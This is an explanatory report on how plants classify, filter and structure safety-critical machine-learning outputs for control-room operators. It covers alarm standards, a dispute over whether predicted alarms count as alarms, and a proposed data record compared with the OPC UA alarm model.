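# Showing safety-critical machine-learning outputs to the operators of industrial plants: classification, filtering, data integrity and human supervision

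## How industrial plants are supervised and where machine learning enters

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water systems run mostly under automatic control, with computers keeping temperatures, pressures, flows and levels near chosen values. An operator supervises the process, usually from a control room, and steps in when the automation cannot handle a problem. For decades, nearly every warning an operator received was an alarm that sounded when a measurement crossed a fixed limit. Many plants now also run machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on past data rather than from hand-written rules. A machine-learning output is anything such a model produces about the plant: a score, estimate, forecast, diagnosis, recommendation, piece of text or control action. Some of these outputs bear on safety, and they can arrive much faster than anyone can read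 them. Plant owners therefore have to decide which outputs an operator should see, in what form, and how far to trust the data behind them.

### The control room

Automatic control works in loops. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a set point (the value the plant should hold) and calculates a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker applies it. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute on the computers that run physical equipment. The operator mostly works one level above the loop. In a blast furnace, for example, the operator chooses a temperature and the automatic loops supply the energy to reach it (Kluge, *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, 2014).

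The control system is the set of computers that measure and regulate the process and supply data to the operator's screens. A refinery or power station usually has a distributed control system, in which local controllers near the equipment work under a central supervisory layer. Water networks and pipelines, which cover long distances, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which a control centre polls remote sites at set intervals. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples, so a reading on a water operator's screen may be a minute old before any model processes it. Plants store past measurements in a database called a historian, which later supplies data for training models.

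The human-machine interface (HMI) consists of the screens, sounds and controls through which the operator sees and changes the process. Kluge reports that three or four screens on a desk is common, and that some systems have 1,000 detailed displays and 20 overviews. An operator paging through the details can lose sight of the plant as a whole, which researchers call the keyhole effect. One display normally shows the alarm list, a running table of conditions that need attention. A notification is any message the system sends to a person. An alarm is a notification to the operator of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, and industry standards apply that definition much more strictly than everyday speech does.

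A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it automatically brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers have traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the control system so that a fault in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two exchange information. Where the two are kept separate, a bad model output can mislead the operator but cannot stop the safety system from acting. However, the safety system covers only the hazards its designers identified in advance, so people still have to notice any others.

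A typical refinery shift, in Kluge's account, has a shift leader, one console operator and two to five field workers, who check sensor readings in person and arrive first when something breaks. In an uneventful hour, the console operator scans displays, trims set points, tests standby equipment, logs events and coordinates maintenance by telephone. This monitoring may be more active than it looks. In the abstract of a talk at George Mason University's Krasnow Institute, Emilie Roth called the view that it is passive a common assumption. She and three colleagues had observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian nuclear plants to learn what guides their monitoring during normal running. If monitoring is active work, a message from a machine-learning model interrupts that work even when nothing is wrong at the plant.

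The operator's job changes during an upset. One failure pushes neighbouring equipment out of its normal range, and each excursion sets off its own warning. In a severe nuclear failure, 500 alarm indicators can change state in the first minute and more than 800 within two, figures Kluge takes from the engineering psychologists Wickens and Hollands. The operator has to separate cause from consequence while the process keeps changing, and a correction may take minutes to show any effect. Only some faults have a written procedure. Shutting down protects people, but the plant loses production during both the shutdown and the restart, so the operator also has to weigh money against caution. Kluge cites an estimate that petrochemical plants lose 3–8% of capacity to non-routine situations, or roughly $10 billion a year, which probably explains much of the commercial interest in predicting them.

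### Levels of plant computing

Engineers often use the Purdue model to draw a plant's computing as a stack, with field equipment at the bottom and office networks at the top. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight other security agencies.

| Level | What sits there | Typical use of models |
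|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run individual loops | Lightweight pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-system servers and the operator's HMI | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
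| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian, production-management systems | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, office and corporate systems | Language models and software agents; analysis of plant and business data together |

In this scheme, predictive models mostly run at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in response to text, mostly run at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the plant network.

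A model used for planning, at the top of the stack, can affect operators' work even if they never see its output. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* reports that Saudi Aramco has put models that combine engineering equations with plant data into its refinery planning, where they help choose feedstocks and blends, and that the companies involved give prediction accuracy of up to 98.5% in key units. In many plants, a process engineer turns the site plan into daily production orders for each unit, and the operator has to run the unit to those orders. A planning error can therefore reach the control room in an order that doesn't show a model was involved.

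### What the models produce

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) classifies the uses of machine learning in infrastructure as descriptive, prescriptive, predictive and proactive. For a control room, it is more useful to classify them by the output the operator sees, because each kind of output needs a different check.

An anomaly score measures how far current readings depart from the pattern of normal operation. ControlRooms sells a detector that follows thousands of instruments together and flags unusual combinations before any conventional alarm sounds, according to its press release in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. An anomaly score does not identify a cause, and it can be high simply because an event is rare. A deliberate unit restart, for example, may get a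 very high score from a model trained on steady running.

A fault diagnosis identifies the cause of a problem. For example, when the measured flow through a pipe falls, a model might attribute this to a sticking valve rather than a failing flow meter. The operator will decide where to send a field worker based on the diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none.

Some models estimate a quantity that no instrument measures directly. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) describes one that TotalEnergies tried on a delayed coker at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. A delayed coker cracks heavy residual oil into lighter products and solid coke, which collects in large drums. The drums fill and empty over a 24-hour cycle, at a rate that varies with pressure, temperature, composition and feed. The Honeywell model calculated the state of the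 cycle every hour and warned when drums fell out of sync.

The same pilot also forecast dips in steam pressure, which had been tripping a compressor and shutting the unit down, leading to flaring and fines. Operators had too little time to prevent this by switching off less important equipment. The model predicted five dips, on average 12 minutes ahead. The CISA guidance includes a fictional planning exercise in which generator failures must be predicted 30 days in advance. A 12-minute forecast clearly belongs with the operator, but a 30-day forecast should go to whoever schedules maintenance, since it would mostly take up room on the operator's screen.

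A recommendation proposes an action. At Port Arthur, when an alarm occurs, a second Honeywell tool shows earlier occurrences and the responses that worked. It is meant for newer operators facing a situation for the first time. Recommendations require more assumptions than the other outputs, about both the cause and the ranking of goals, including how production ranks against safety.

Generated text is the newest use of machine learning in plant supervision. ControlRooms offers AI-drafted summaries and audio recaps for shift handovers, to replace notes that the company describes as spotty in its release. It is much harder for an incoming operator to question an omission from such a summary than a sentence in it.

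Finally, a model can control equipment directly. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene purification tower about every 15 minutes, to keep the level steady while recovering waste heat. Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator of the tower. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company connected the model to the control system only after operators had spent six months reviewing its suggested settings and typing in the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, and the plant has since used it routinely for more than four years. Fixed limits constrain its actions, the ordinary alarms and interlocks stay active, and the operator can switch it off. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied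 the algorithm, announced its formal adoption as a world first. The companies themselves report that the model uses about 40% less steam than manual control, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage.

The Yokkaichi case shows that whether a model's output is a recommendation or a control action depends as much on how the model is connected to the plant as on its algorithm. For six months the model made recommendations. It then began taking control actions, so the operator now needed to know what it had just done and whether it was nearing its limits.

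### How the volume and speed differ from ordinary alarms

A fixed-limit alarm activates only when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers configured in advance, so the alarm list contains only messages that somebody decided to allow. A model can produce output continuously. If it scores each of a plant's 5,000 instruments every minute, it produces 7.2 million scores a day (5,000 × 60 × 24). That is too many to show an operator, so somebody picks a cut-off. If one score in 10,000 passes it, the operator still gets 720 messages a day, or one every two minutes. A cut-off that passes a tenth as many scores leaves 72 messages, but it discards any real fault that scored between the two cut-offs. These figures are only illustrative, and in practice the messages would bunch together because neighbouring instruments respond to the same disturbance, which would make them harder to read.

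Several models can also produce messages about one event. Suppose a coker had every kind of output described above, and its steam pressure began to fall. The operator might get a forecast of the drop, high anomaly scores on the steam line and on two or three flows near it, a diagnosis, a recommendation to shed load, and then the ordinary low-pressure alarm. The handover summary would describe the event some hours later. If all the models use the same pressure transmitter, a fault in it can make them all wrong together, and an operator could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

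An operator can check an ordinary alarm against the value on the screen that triggered it. A forecast is meant to arrive while the values still look normal, so the operator must either act on a problem that is not yet visible or wait and lose warning time. The forecast may also have changed a minute later.

### Assistants on sale in 2026

Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, began selling its Experion Operations Assistant in March 2026, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The product combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of trouble before an alarm. This brings language models into the control room, below the office levels where the security agencies place them in their table. Honeywell reports that the pilot version made its predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the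 alarm would have occurred.

That figure should be read with caution. An earlier release from Honeywell (2025) gave an average of 12 minutes, based on only five steam events on the single coker at Port Arthur. According to Control Global, the project's target there was 10 to 15 minutes, but the team concluded that 15 to 25 would be better. The average on the commercial product falls short of what the Port Arthur team wanted, though the sites and events behind the two numbers may differ. Control Global also reports that a third application in the pilot, which predicts when coke needs clearing from the feed coils, had been tested only once. More seriously, neither release gives the number of false warnings or of alarms that came without warning. These counts matter because a model that warned constantly would also be early for every alarm.

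In June Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that includes the assistant and adds software agents that make some decisions for the operator. Commercial release was announced for the third quarter of the year. Borouge International hosted a live proof of concept at its petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell presents it as a benefit that each operator can be responsible for more of the plant and that less experienced staff can run plants as veterans do. ControlRooms, whose system went on the market in September, says more than 30 plants use it. Both companies point to the retirement of experienced operators as a reason to buy. If they are right about the market, the operators who receive these outputs will on average have more of the plant to watch and less experience to help them judge the outputs.

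In a well-run plant, someone can look up why a conventional alarm exists, who approved it and what the operator should do about it. Decisions about which model outputs operators see are often more scattered. A data scientist sets a cut-off during development, the vendor's software ranks the results, a site engineer picks the display, and the operator closes a window that has popped up too often. The plant may keep no single record of these choices. Some selection is necessary because nobody can read seven million scores, but it is hard to decide who or what should make it, by what criteria, and who is responsible when a warning is never shown.

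## When a model's output should count as an alarm

Plants already have a procedure for deciding what may interrupt an operator, though engineers designed it for measurements that cross fixed limits. It comes from ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation (ISA) published in 2009, and IEC 62682, the international standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) based on it in 2014. The current editions are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) and IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). If a model's output meets the standards' definition of an alarm, it needs a justification, a priority and a documented response. If it doesn't, the plant has much more freedom in how to handle it, but much less guidance.

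### Alarms, alerts, prompts and notices

Under both standards, the abnormal condition that an alarm signals can be an equipment malfunction or a process deviation, and the signal to the operator can be audible, visible or both. exida, an industrial safety consultancy, lists the definition of an alarm alongside those of three other notifications. The model outputs in the table are illustrative.

| Notification | Condition | What the recipient has to do | Possible model output |
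|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Abnormal | Respond in limited time | A controller has failed and the operator must take over |
| Alert | Abnormal, but short of the criteria for an alarm | Assess or act | An unusual combination of readings |
| Prompt | Part of normal operation | Respond in limited time | A request to approve the next step of a batch |
| Notice | Any | Nothing urgent | A handover summary is ready |

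An alarm must be something the operator can act on. A message that a bearing is wearing out is not an alarm if only a maintenance technician can do anything about it, even if the bearing is expensive.

A model's output should count as an alarm only if the condition it indicates is abnormal, and what counts as abnormal depends on what the plant is doing. *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a purified-water system that runs at 70°C and heats itself to 85°C every night to kill bacteria. The high-temperature alarm sounds above 75°C in normal running, and the low-temperature alarm sounds below 80°C during the nightly cleaning, so a reading of 78°C would set off a different alarm in each case.

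An alarm also needs an operator response that can change the outcome. Acknowledging the alarm does not count. For example, *OperAItor* (2026) tests language-model agents on a simulated chemical plant where acknowledging an alarm has no effect on the process or the protective interlocks.

Finally, the time to respond must be limited, although the definition does not specify a number of minutes. In exida's interpretation, a message is not an alarm if the action is not urgent or the consequence of inaction is not imminent. exida also blames much alarm overload on plants that use the alarm list for everything an operator might need to know. Adding model outputs to that list without checking them against the definition would repeat this mistake on a larger scale.

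### Rationalisation and priority

Rationalisation is the documented review in which a plant decides whether each proposed alarm is justified, and sets its limit, priority and response. Suppose a team is reviewing a high-level alarm on a feed tank. To decide whether the alarm is justified, the team first asks what would happen if the operator did nothing, what the operator could do instead, and whether that would work. If the tank would overflow and closing the inlet valve would stop it, the alarm is justified. If doing nothing would cause no harm, or the operator could not prevent the harm, the team rejects the alarm.

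The next step is to set the alarm limit. Suppose the safety system shuts the unit down at 90% full, and in an upset the level rises by 2% a minute. An alarm at 80% would sound five minutes before the shutdown. If closing the valve takes a minute to have any effect, the time available (from the notification to the last moment at which a response still works) is four minutes. An operator who needs one minute to notice the alarm, two to diagnose the cause and one to close the valve would have no margin, so the team would want a lower limit. But if the tank often reaches 78% in ordinary running, a much lower limit would cause frequent false alarms. A good forecast could help here, since it might distinguish a rise that will stop at 78% from one that won't.

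The team then sets a priority, which tells the operator which alarm to deal with first when several are active. It usually follows from the severity of the consequence and the time available. Each site chooses its own boundaries and writes them into its alarm philosophy, the document that governs its alarm system. A simple version might look like this:

| Time available | Minor consequence | Serious consequence | Severe consequence |
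|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 minutes | Probably an alert | Low | Medium |
| 10 to 30 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 10 minutes | Medium | High | High |

If no operator could respond in the time available, the plant needs automatic protection rather than a higher-priority alarm. An alarm's priority is also separate from the model's confidence. A forecast of slightly off-grade product can be 95% certain and still deserve a low priority. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* ranks alarms partly by consequence, with pump trips at priority 1 and product quality at priority 3.

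In the IEC's sequence, the team next assigns the alarm to a class, a group of alarms that share requirements such as testing or training. It then reviews the results, removes rejected alarms from the system and documents its decisions. The procedure is not specific to fixed limits, so a team could also apply it to a steam-pressure forecast. The team would probably struggle to justify the alarm, however, because what the operator can do depends on whether the forecast is right.

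### What makes information safety-critical

Many alarms have nothing to do with safety, and some safety-critical information never causes an alarm. Information is safety-critical when someone relies on it to prevent harm. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), takes its definition of harm from IEC 61508, the main standard on electronic safety systems. That definition includes injury and damage to health, property or the environment.

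Whether an output is safety-critical depends on how people use it. A model's estimate of the level in a tank is ordinary business data when a planner uses it to schedule deliveries. It is safety-critical when the level gauge is broken and an operator uses the estimate to avoid an overflow. Operators can also come to rely on a model without anyone deciding that they should. If it has been right for a year, they may stop checking the instruments it was supposed to supplement, and an output that the plant introduced as a convenience becomes safety-critical.

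TR 5469 classifies AI into six usage levels by its relation to a safety function, which is intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in a particular hazardous event. Most of the plant examples here are illustrative.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | A model that shuts down a furnace |
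| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the system's own equipment |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model that helps engineers derive shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A forecast that helps operators avoid some shutdowns |
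| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it has no effect on it | A planning model on a separate network |

The furnace model, at level A1, performs a safety function, so the furnace may not shut down if the model fails. The forecast, at level C, only influences a safety function. If it fails, the shutdown still works but may have to act more often.

The border between C and D is harder to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators can then act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, at which an independent emergency shutdown triggers automatically.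 Conventional gas-flow simulations take hours, which is too slow for a leak that develops in seconds. On experimental data from releases in an open-ended channel, the average error in the leak rate was 0.052 grams per second.

Flehmig and colleagues put the system at level D, because the shutdown works whatever the models produce. That independence is valuable, but level C seems a better fit. TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act (its demand rate), and the hydrogen forecast is meant to reduce the number of emergency shutdowns. A forecast that wrongly showed the gas dispersing could also lead an operator to wait, leaving the shutdown as the only protection. In this design the models and the shutdown use the same inputs, so one bad sensor could both mislead the operator and delay the shutdown.

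At level D, engineers can rely on existing safety methods whatever kind of AI they use, and the model may keep learning while in service, which level C does not allow. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also divides AI technology into three classes: Class I meets existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known set of methods that reduces risk enough. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so developers have a strong incentive to choose level D. But most safety-related outputs shown to an operator, such as a forecast during a leak, belong at level C because they are meant to change what the operator does.

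TR 5469 covers AI in protective equipment and in the development of that equipment, but it offers no method for AI used in what IEC 61508 calls information for end users. This is a large gap for control rooms. A plant can use the levels in TR 5469 to classify an operator-facing model, but the document does not explain how to design the message.

### Outputs that are hard to classify

An anomaly score with no known cause is usually an alert, because a rationalisation team could write only "investigate" in the response column, and the definition of an alert covers assessment. *Pattern-Based Time-Series Risk Scoring for Anomaly Detection and Alert Filtering* (2024), a study of predictive maintenance at the company SparkCognition, separates recorded malfunctions from periods in which a model merely detects abnormal behaviour. An unexplained pattern could be the first sign of a serious problem,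 but making every such pattern an alarm wouldn't help the operator identify the dangerous one. If engineers find that a particular pattern has preceded overheating in a particular reactor, they can write a specific response, and the output may then qualify as an alarm.

A prediction that a pump will fail in 30 days should be an alert to the maintenance planner. But if the estimate drops to six hours overnight, the planner may be asleep and the operator may need to start the standby pump. The plant should decide in advance at what point the alert should go to the operator instead, and at what point it should become an alarm.

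A recommendation that contradicts an active alarm is harder to classify. Suppose the high-level alarm on the feed tank is active and its documented response is to close the inlet, but the model recommends leaving the inlet open because it attributes the high reading to a faulty transmitter. This recommendation is advice about a response and doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of notification. According to Alford and colleagues, software that analyses an abnormal situation and recommends a response is an extra layer on the alarm system. This suggests that the recommendation should appear with the alarm and leave the alarm unchanged. The disagreement also means that either the transmitter or the model is probably wrong, and that abnormal condition warrants its own alert.

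The model might be right. The *OperAItor* design is based on the principle that the right intervention depends on the underlying state of the process, so an operator should not treat each alarm as a separate problem. But wrongly leaving the inlet open may overflow the tank, which is much worse than losing some production by closing it unnecessarily. The operator should therefore follow the documented response until they have independent evidence, such as a field worker's reading of a local gauge.

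How to classify a warning that a model has become unreliable depends on what the model does. At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, where a learned controller moves two valves, the warning should generally be an alarm, because equipment has malfunctioned and the operator has to take over before the tower level drifts too far. If the model only supplies forecasts, the operator has to go back to watching the steam pressure directly, and the warning is probably an alert unless an upset is under way. If the model drafts handover summaries, a notice to the engineer who maintains it may be enough, provided the operators know not to use the summaries.

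The absence of a warning is weak evidence that the model is working. The National Academies explain that a neural network learns to represent only the features it needed in training. The network can therefore represent a new situation that differs in some other way much as it represents familiar ones, so a detector built to catch unfamiliar inputs will miss some of them.

### The dispute over predicted alarms

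The remaining case, and the most important commercially, is a model that forecasts that an ordinary alarm will sound in eight minutes. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012), a guidance document that supports ISA-18.2, excludes model-based predictive alarming. ISA explained that many uses produce no notifications, and that those produced are "often alerts and not alarms", either because they are not immediately urgent or because the system cannot handle them as alarms. It added that a later version might cover the technique as it became more common.

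The argument that a predicted alarm is an alarm runs as follows.

1. Every alarm is already a kind of forecast. Engineers set the limit below the point of harm because they expect a rising level to keep rising. The objection is that an ordinary alarm still reports something true now, which the operator can check on the screen. ISA does count rate-of-change alarms and virtual sensors, which are models that estimate a value online, as basic alarming, so a calculated value is no obstacle in itself. But those calculations describe the present too.
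2. A plant that is heading for trouble is already in an abnormal condition. That is true only if the forecast is. If three forecasts in ten come true, the other seven are alarms about a plant that was fine.
3. The operator has a specific response, and waiting would make it useless. At Port Arthur, operators could switch off less important equipment before the steam pressure fell. However, acting early has a cost when the forecast is wrong, and the documented response to the ordinary alarm may not suit a plant that hasn't yet reached that state.

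If all three premises hold, the forecast satisfies every condition in the definition.

The opposing argument, that it is only an alert, has these premises.

1. The operator can wait for the ordinary alarm, since rationalisation was supposed to give that alarm a limit with enough time to respond. The objection is that some alarms don't leave enough time, as with the steam system at Port Arthur.
2. Control systems cannot handle a forecast as an alarm. This was a remark about software in 2012, and vendors can change software. A more lasting difficulty is deciding when a forecast alarm is over. In *OperAItor*, a high alarm with limit L and margin h clears when the measurement falls below L − h. A forecast can disappear because the operator fixed the problem, because the model's estimate changed, or because its data feed stopped, and the operator needs to know which.
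3. A forecast alarm duplicates the ordinary one, so a single event produces two alarms. A plant could suppress the ordinary alarm after the operator acknowledges the forecast, but this removes a warning that doesn't depend on the model. The objection to the premise is that an alert also takes up attention. Relabelling the forecast helps only if the plant displays alerts less intrusively.

The premise about waiting for the ordinary alarm seems to decide most cases, and a plant can test it by comparing the time that alarm leaves with the time the response takes. If the ordinary alarm leaves ten minutes and the response takes five, the operator can safely wait, so a forecast that comes eight minutes earlier is an alert. If the ordinary alarm leaves four minutes and the response takes nine, the same forecast raises the time available to twelve minutes and makes an effective response possible,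 so it is a serious candidate for an alarm. If the response takes fifteen minutes instead of nine, even the forecast comes too late and the plant needs a different safeguard.

The premise about abnormality still needs evidence that the forecasts are usually right. *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* (2024) sets out a benchmark for predicting rare events in chemical processes that includes a useful way to measure this. Its alarm system has several levels, each with a theoretical probability that an active alarm will go on to the next. Researchers then run simulations, 50 for example, and measure the share of alarms that do. If the theoretical probability is 60% and only 30% of alarms reach the next level, there are too many false warnings. If 90% do, the model is probably missing cases or warning late. The benchmark's measure is the absolute difference between the theoretical and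 measured probabilities, so it penalises both errors.

A forecast should count as an alarm when the response has to begin before the ordinary alarm would sound, the plant has written down a specific response, and tests at that plant show that enough of the forecasts come true. Otherwise it should be an alert. Either way, the ordinary alarm should stay in place, because some events will happen without being forecast. How many false forecasts operators can tolerate is an empirical question that the definition of an alarm doesn't settle.

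### Guidance on alerts and the next edition of ISA-18.2

Calling a forecast an alert used to determine very little about how it should be handled. As exida pointed out, ISA-18.2 defines the term but gives no requirements or guidance for handling alerts, and the definition covers only messages for the operator. Even specialists used the term loosely. Alford and colleagues, who all chaired working groups on the standard's technical reports, wrote that an alert might not concern an abnormal situation, although the definition limits alerts to abnormal conditions.

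ISA's technical report ISA-TR18.2.8, *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023), addresses this. It defines alerts, prompts and notices for operators and other roles, so the 30-day pump forecast now has a recognised name when it goes to a maintenance planner. It also describes how to develop, implement and review notifications, and aims to keep them timely and relevant without overloading the recipient.

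But the report is guidance, and ISA-18.2 requires rationalisation only for alarms. A plant can therefore follow the standard while a model sends its operators hundreds of alerts a day that no team has reviewed, and a vendor can avoid the review by calling every output an alert. The sensible remedy is to review any model output that will interrupt an operator, whatever its label, using the same questions about consequence, response and time.

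It is unclear whether the next edition of ISA-18.2 will address predicted alarms. ISA announced in 2022 that work on it would begin the following year, but did not mention predictions. A separate ISA working group on digitalisation set out to write guidance on moving alarm data between systems, which is a different problem. The 2016 edition is still current, and IEC intends to leave its own standard unchanged until its stability date of 2027. Both standards discuss model-based alarming, but for now each plant has to write its own rule for predicted alarms into its alarm philosophy.

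## What information each output should carry

Any rule a plant writes for predicted alarms will depend on facts about each forecast, such as how long the operator has to respond and what will happen if nobody does. Software can apply the rule only if those facts arrive with the forecast in a form it can read. If a model sends the message "Reactor 2 may overheat soon", an experienced operator could probably work out what it means, but a filter can't tell whether "soon" is ten minutes or ten hours. Nor can a screen show the message beside the right reactor unless the software can link "Reactor 2" to a particular piece of equipment.

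A structured record splits the message into named fields, each holding one value in an agreed format. A data taxonomy defines the fields every output has and the values each field can take, which are either words from a short list or numbers in an agreed unit. The values have to be standardized because one control room may receive outputs from several vendors. If one vendor marks its most urgent messages "high", another "1" and a third "0.9", a filter can't sort the messages by urgency without a separate translation for each vendor.

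### Nine questions about every output

The nine fields below draw on existing schemes and on the decisions a control room has to make. The set as a whole does not come from a published standard. Each record would also need a unique identifier and the time the model issued it.

| Field | Permitted values | Usual source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Measured, estimated, predicted, recommended, generated | Engineers, once for each type of output |
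| Equipment concerned | An identifier from the plant's equipment register | The register |
| Possible consequence | None, minor, serious, severe, unknown | The rationalisation team |
| Time available | The clock time of the last useful response; unknown; not applicable | The forecast, combined with known response times |
| Confidence | A probability for a stated event in a stated period; none given | The model |
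| State of the input data | Good, uncertain, bad, unknown | The control system |
| Model and version | An identifier for the exact model; not applicable | The software that runs the model |
| Intended recipient | A role, such as operator or maintenance planner; log only | A rule from the rationalisation team |
| Automatic action | None, planned, taken, failed, unknown, with a description | The control system |

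**Kind of claim.** The kind of claim determines how the operator can check the output. For example, nobody can confirm a prediction until the time it refers to. Anomaly scores and fault diagnoses count as estimates because they describe the plant's current state. A control action can be labelled as a recommendation that the system has already carried out, with the details in the last field. Ordinary measurements need a label too, or an operator could mistake a calculated tank level for a gauge reading.

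The type of model is a poor substitute for this field. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for the marine industry, group models by task, such as classifying data, predicting numerical values or generating new samples. Sensor readings are one example of the predicted values, so a model that "predicts" in this sense may be estimating a reading for the present. The guidelines also exclude language models, which some plants now use to write shift summaries.

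**Equipment concerned.** An identifier from the equipment register lets software link an output to the plant's other records on the same machine. *Data Architecture and Analytics Requirements for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (Agarwal, Joe and colleagues, 2022) sets out requirements for maintaining the pumps that supply river water to the condensers at the Salem nuclear plant. It notes that replacing a pump or motor usually changes the baseline of the measurements. A model trained on the old motor might therefore give the new one a high anomaly score. If the score and the work order for the replacement have the same identifier, software can show the operator that technicians changed the motor the day before.

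Each output should state the **possible consequence**, which is what the rationalisation team judged would happen if nobody responded. Like an alarm's priority, the consequence should stay separate from the model's confidence.

**Time available.** A deadline works better as a clock time than as a number of minutes. If a record created at 14:00 gives "14 minutes" and the operator opens it at 14:05, the figure is wrong, whereas "respond by 14:14" remains correct until the model revises its forecast. Many outputs have no deadline, and marking them "not applicable" distinguishes them from outputs whose deadline nobody has worked out.

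**Confidence.** The confidence field has to name the event and the period, because a bare "80%" could be the chance that a pump fails today or the chance that it fails this year. The number is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. Many anomaly detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 that is not a probability. For those, the entry should be "none given", since an operator would naturally read 0.97 as 97%.

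Each output should show the **state of the input data**, which the confidence figure doesn't cover. A model that can't detect a broken sensor can still give a 95% probability based on its readings. The age of the data also matters. The Salem plant's system stores most process measurements once a minute, but the inlet pressure of the pumps only every 12 hours. A model that combined them could be using a temperature from the last minute and a pressure from the previous shift.

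Each output should identify the model and version that produced it, because retraining can change how often a model warns and what it misses. Engineers need the version to count false warnings separately for each one, and to find every message that a faulty version produced. For a language model, the identifier should also cover the instructions and data sources that the vendor has set up, because changing those can change the text as much as changing the model does.

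The **intended recipient** field should hold a role, because people change shifts. For an output such as the 30-day pump forecast, the role has to change as the deadline approaches, so the rationalisation team needs to write a rule for choosing the recipient instead of a fixed entry.

**Automatic action.** An operator who doesn't know that a model has already opened a cooling valve may misread the falling temperature, or may open a second valve and overcool the reactor. Marking an action "planned" gives the operator a chance to intervene, and marking it "failed" warns that an expected action did not happen. The learned controller at Yokkaichi moves its valves routinely, so a separate notification for every movement would be useless. The software can log the movements and show the operator only the current state.

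### The OPC UA alarm model

OPC Unified Architecture (OPC UA) is a standard that lets industrial devices and software from different makers exchange data. Its model for alarms and conditions is the closest match to the nine fields because it gives each alarm a structured record. IEC published the fourth edition of the international version, IEC 62541-9, as *OPC unified architecture* in April 2026.

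The OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) builds its alarm model in layers. A condition represents the state of a system or component, such as a temperature above its limit or a device that needs maintenance. An acknowledgeable condition adds a field for whether the operator has seen it and an optional one for whether they have dealt with it. An alarm adds an active state and optional states for suppression and shelving, which lets an operator hide an alarm temporarily. Every condition also has a source, class, severity and comment, and a field for the quality of the data behind it.

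Some of these fields suit machine learning fairly well. The OPC Foundation separates the source of an alarm from its input, so a high-temperature alarm can name a motor as the source and a sensor as the input. But there is only one input field, so if an alarm depends on several measurements, the system has to pick one. A model may use forty measurements, and an operator comparing two warnings couldn't see from the input fields that both depended on the same faulty transmitter.

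Severity is a number from 1 to 1,000 that indicates urgency, and the OPC Foundation recommends values above 400 for alarms. The number combines how serious a consequence is with how soon it will happen. A minor problem due in two minutes and a disaster due in an hour might both get 600, and a filter could not tell them apart from that number. Larger numbers are more urgent on this scale, but the most serious alarms in *OperAItor*'s simulated plant have priority 1, so connecting two such systems without converting the values could reverse the order. Every change in severity also triggers a new event notification, so a forecasting model that raised the severity each minute as a deadline approached would add to the flood of messages that the plant's staff wanted to prevent.

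The active state causes a more basic problem, because an alarm is active when the situation it represents currently exists, and forecast overheating does not exist yet. An engineer can work around this by defining the condition as "the model forecasts overheating", but the operator's alarm list then needs another way to distinguish forecast overheating from actual overheating. OPC UA's condition classes, which include process, maintenance, safety and statistical, help only a little, because the statistical class would cover both a simple average and a neural network.

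OPC UA's general fields for conditions and alarms have no place for a probability, a model version or a deadline. The OPC Foundation leaves alarm response times to IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2, so a plant can work out during rationalisation how long an operator has to respond but have no standard field for sending that time. The general fields also don't cover a model's action on the plant. OPC UA can log automatic suppression and who acknowledged or shelved an alarm, but these are actions on the alarm rather than the plant.

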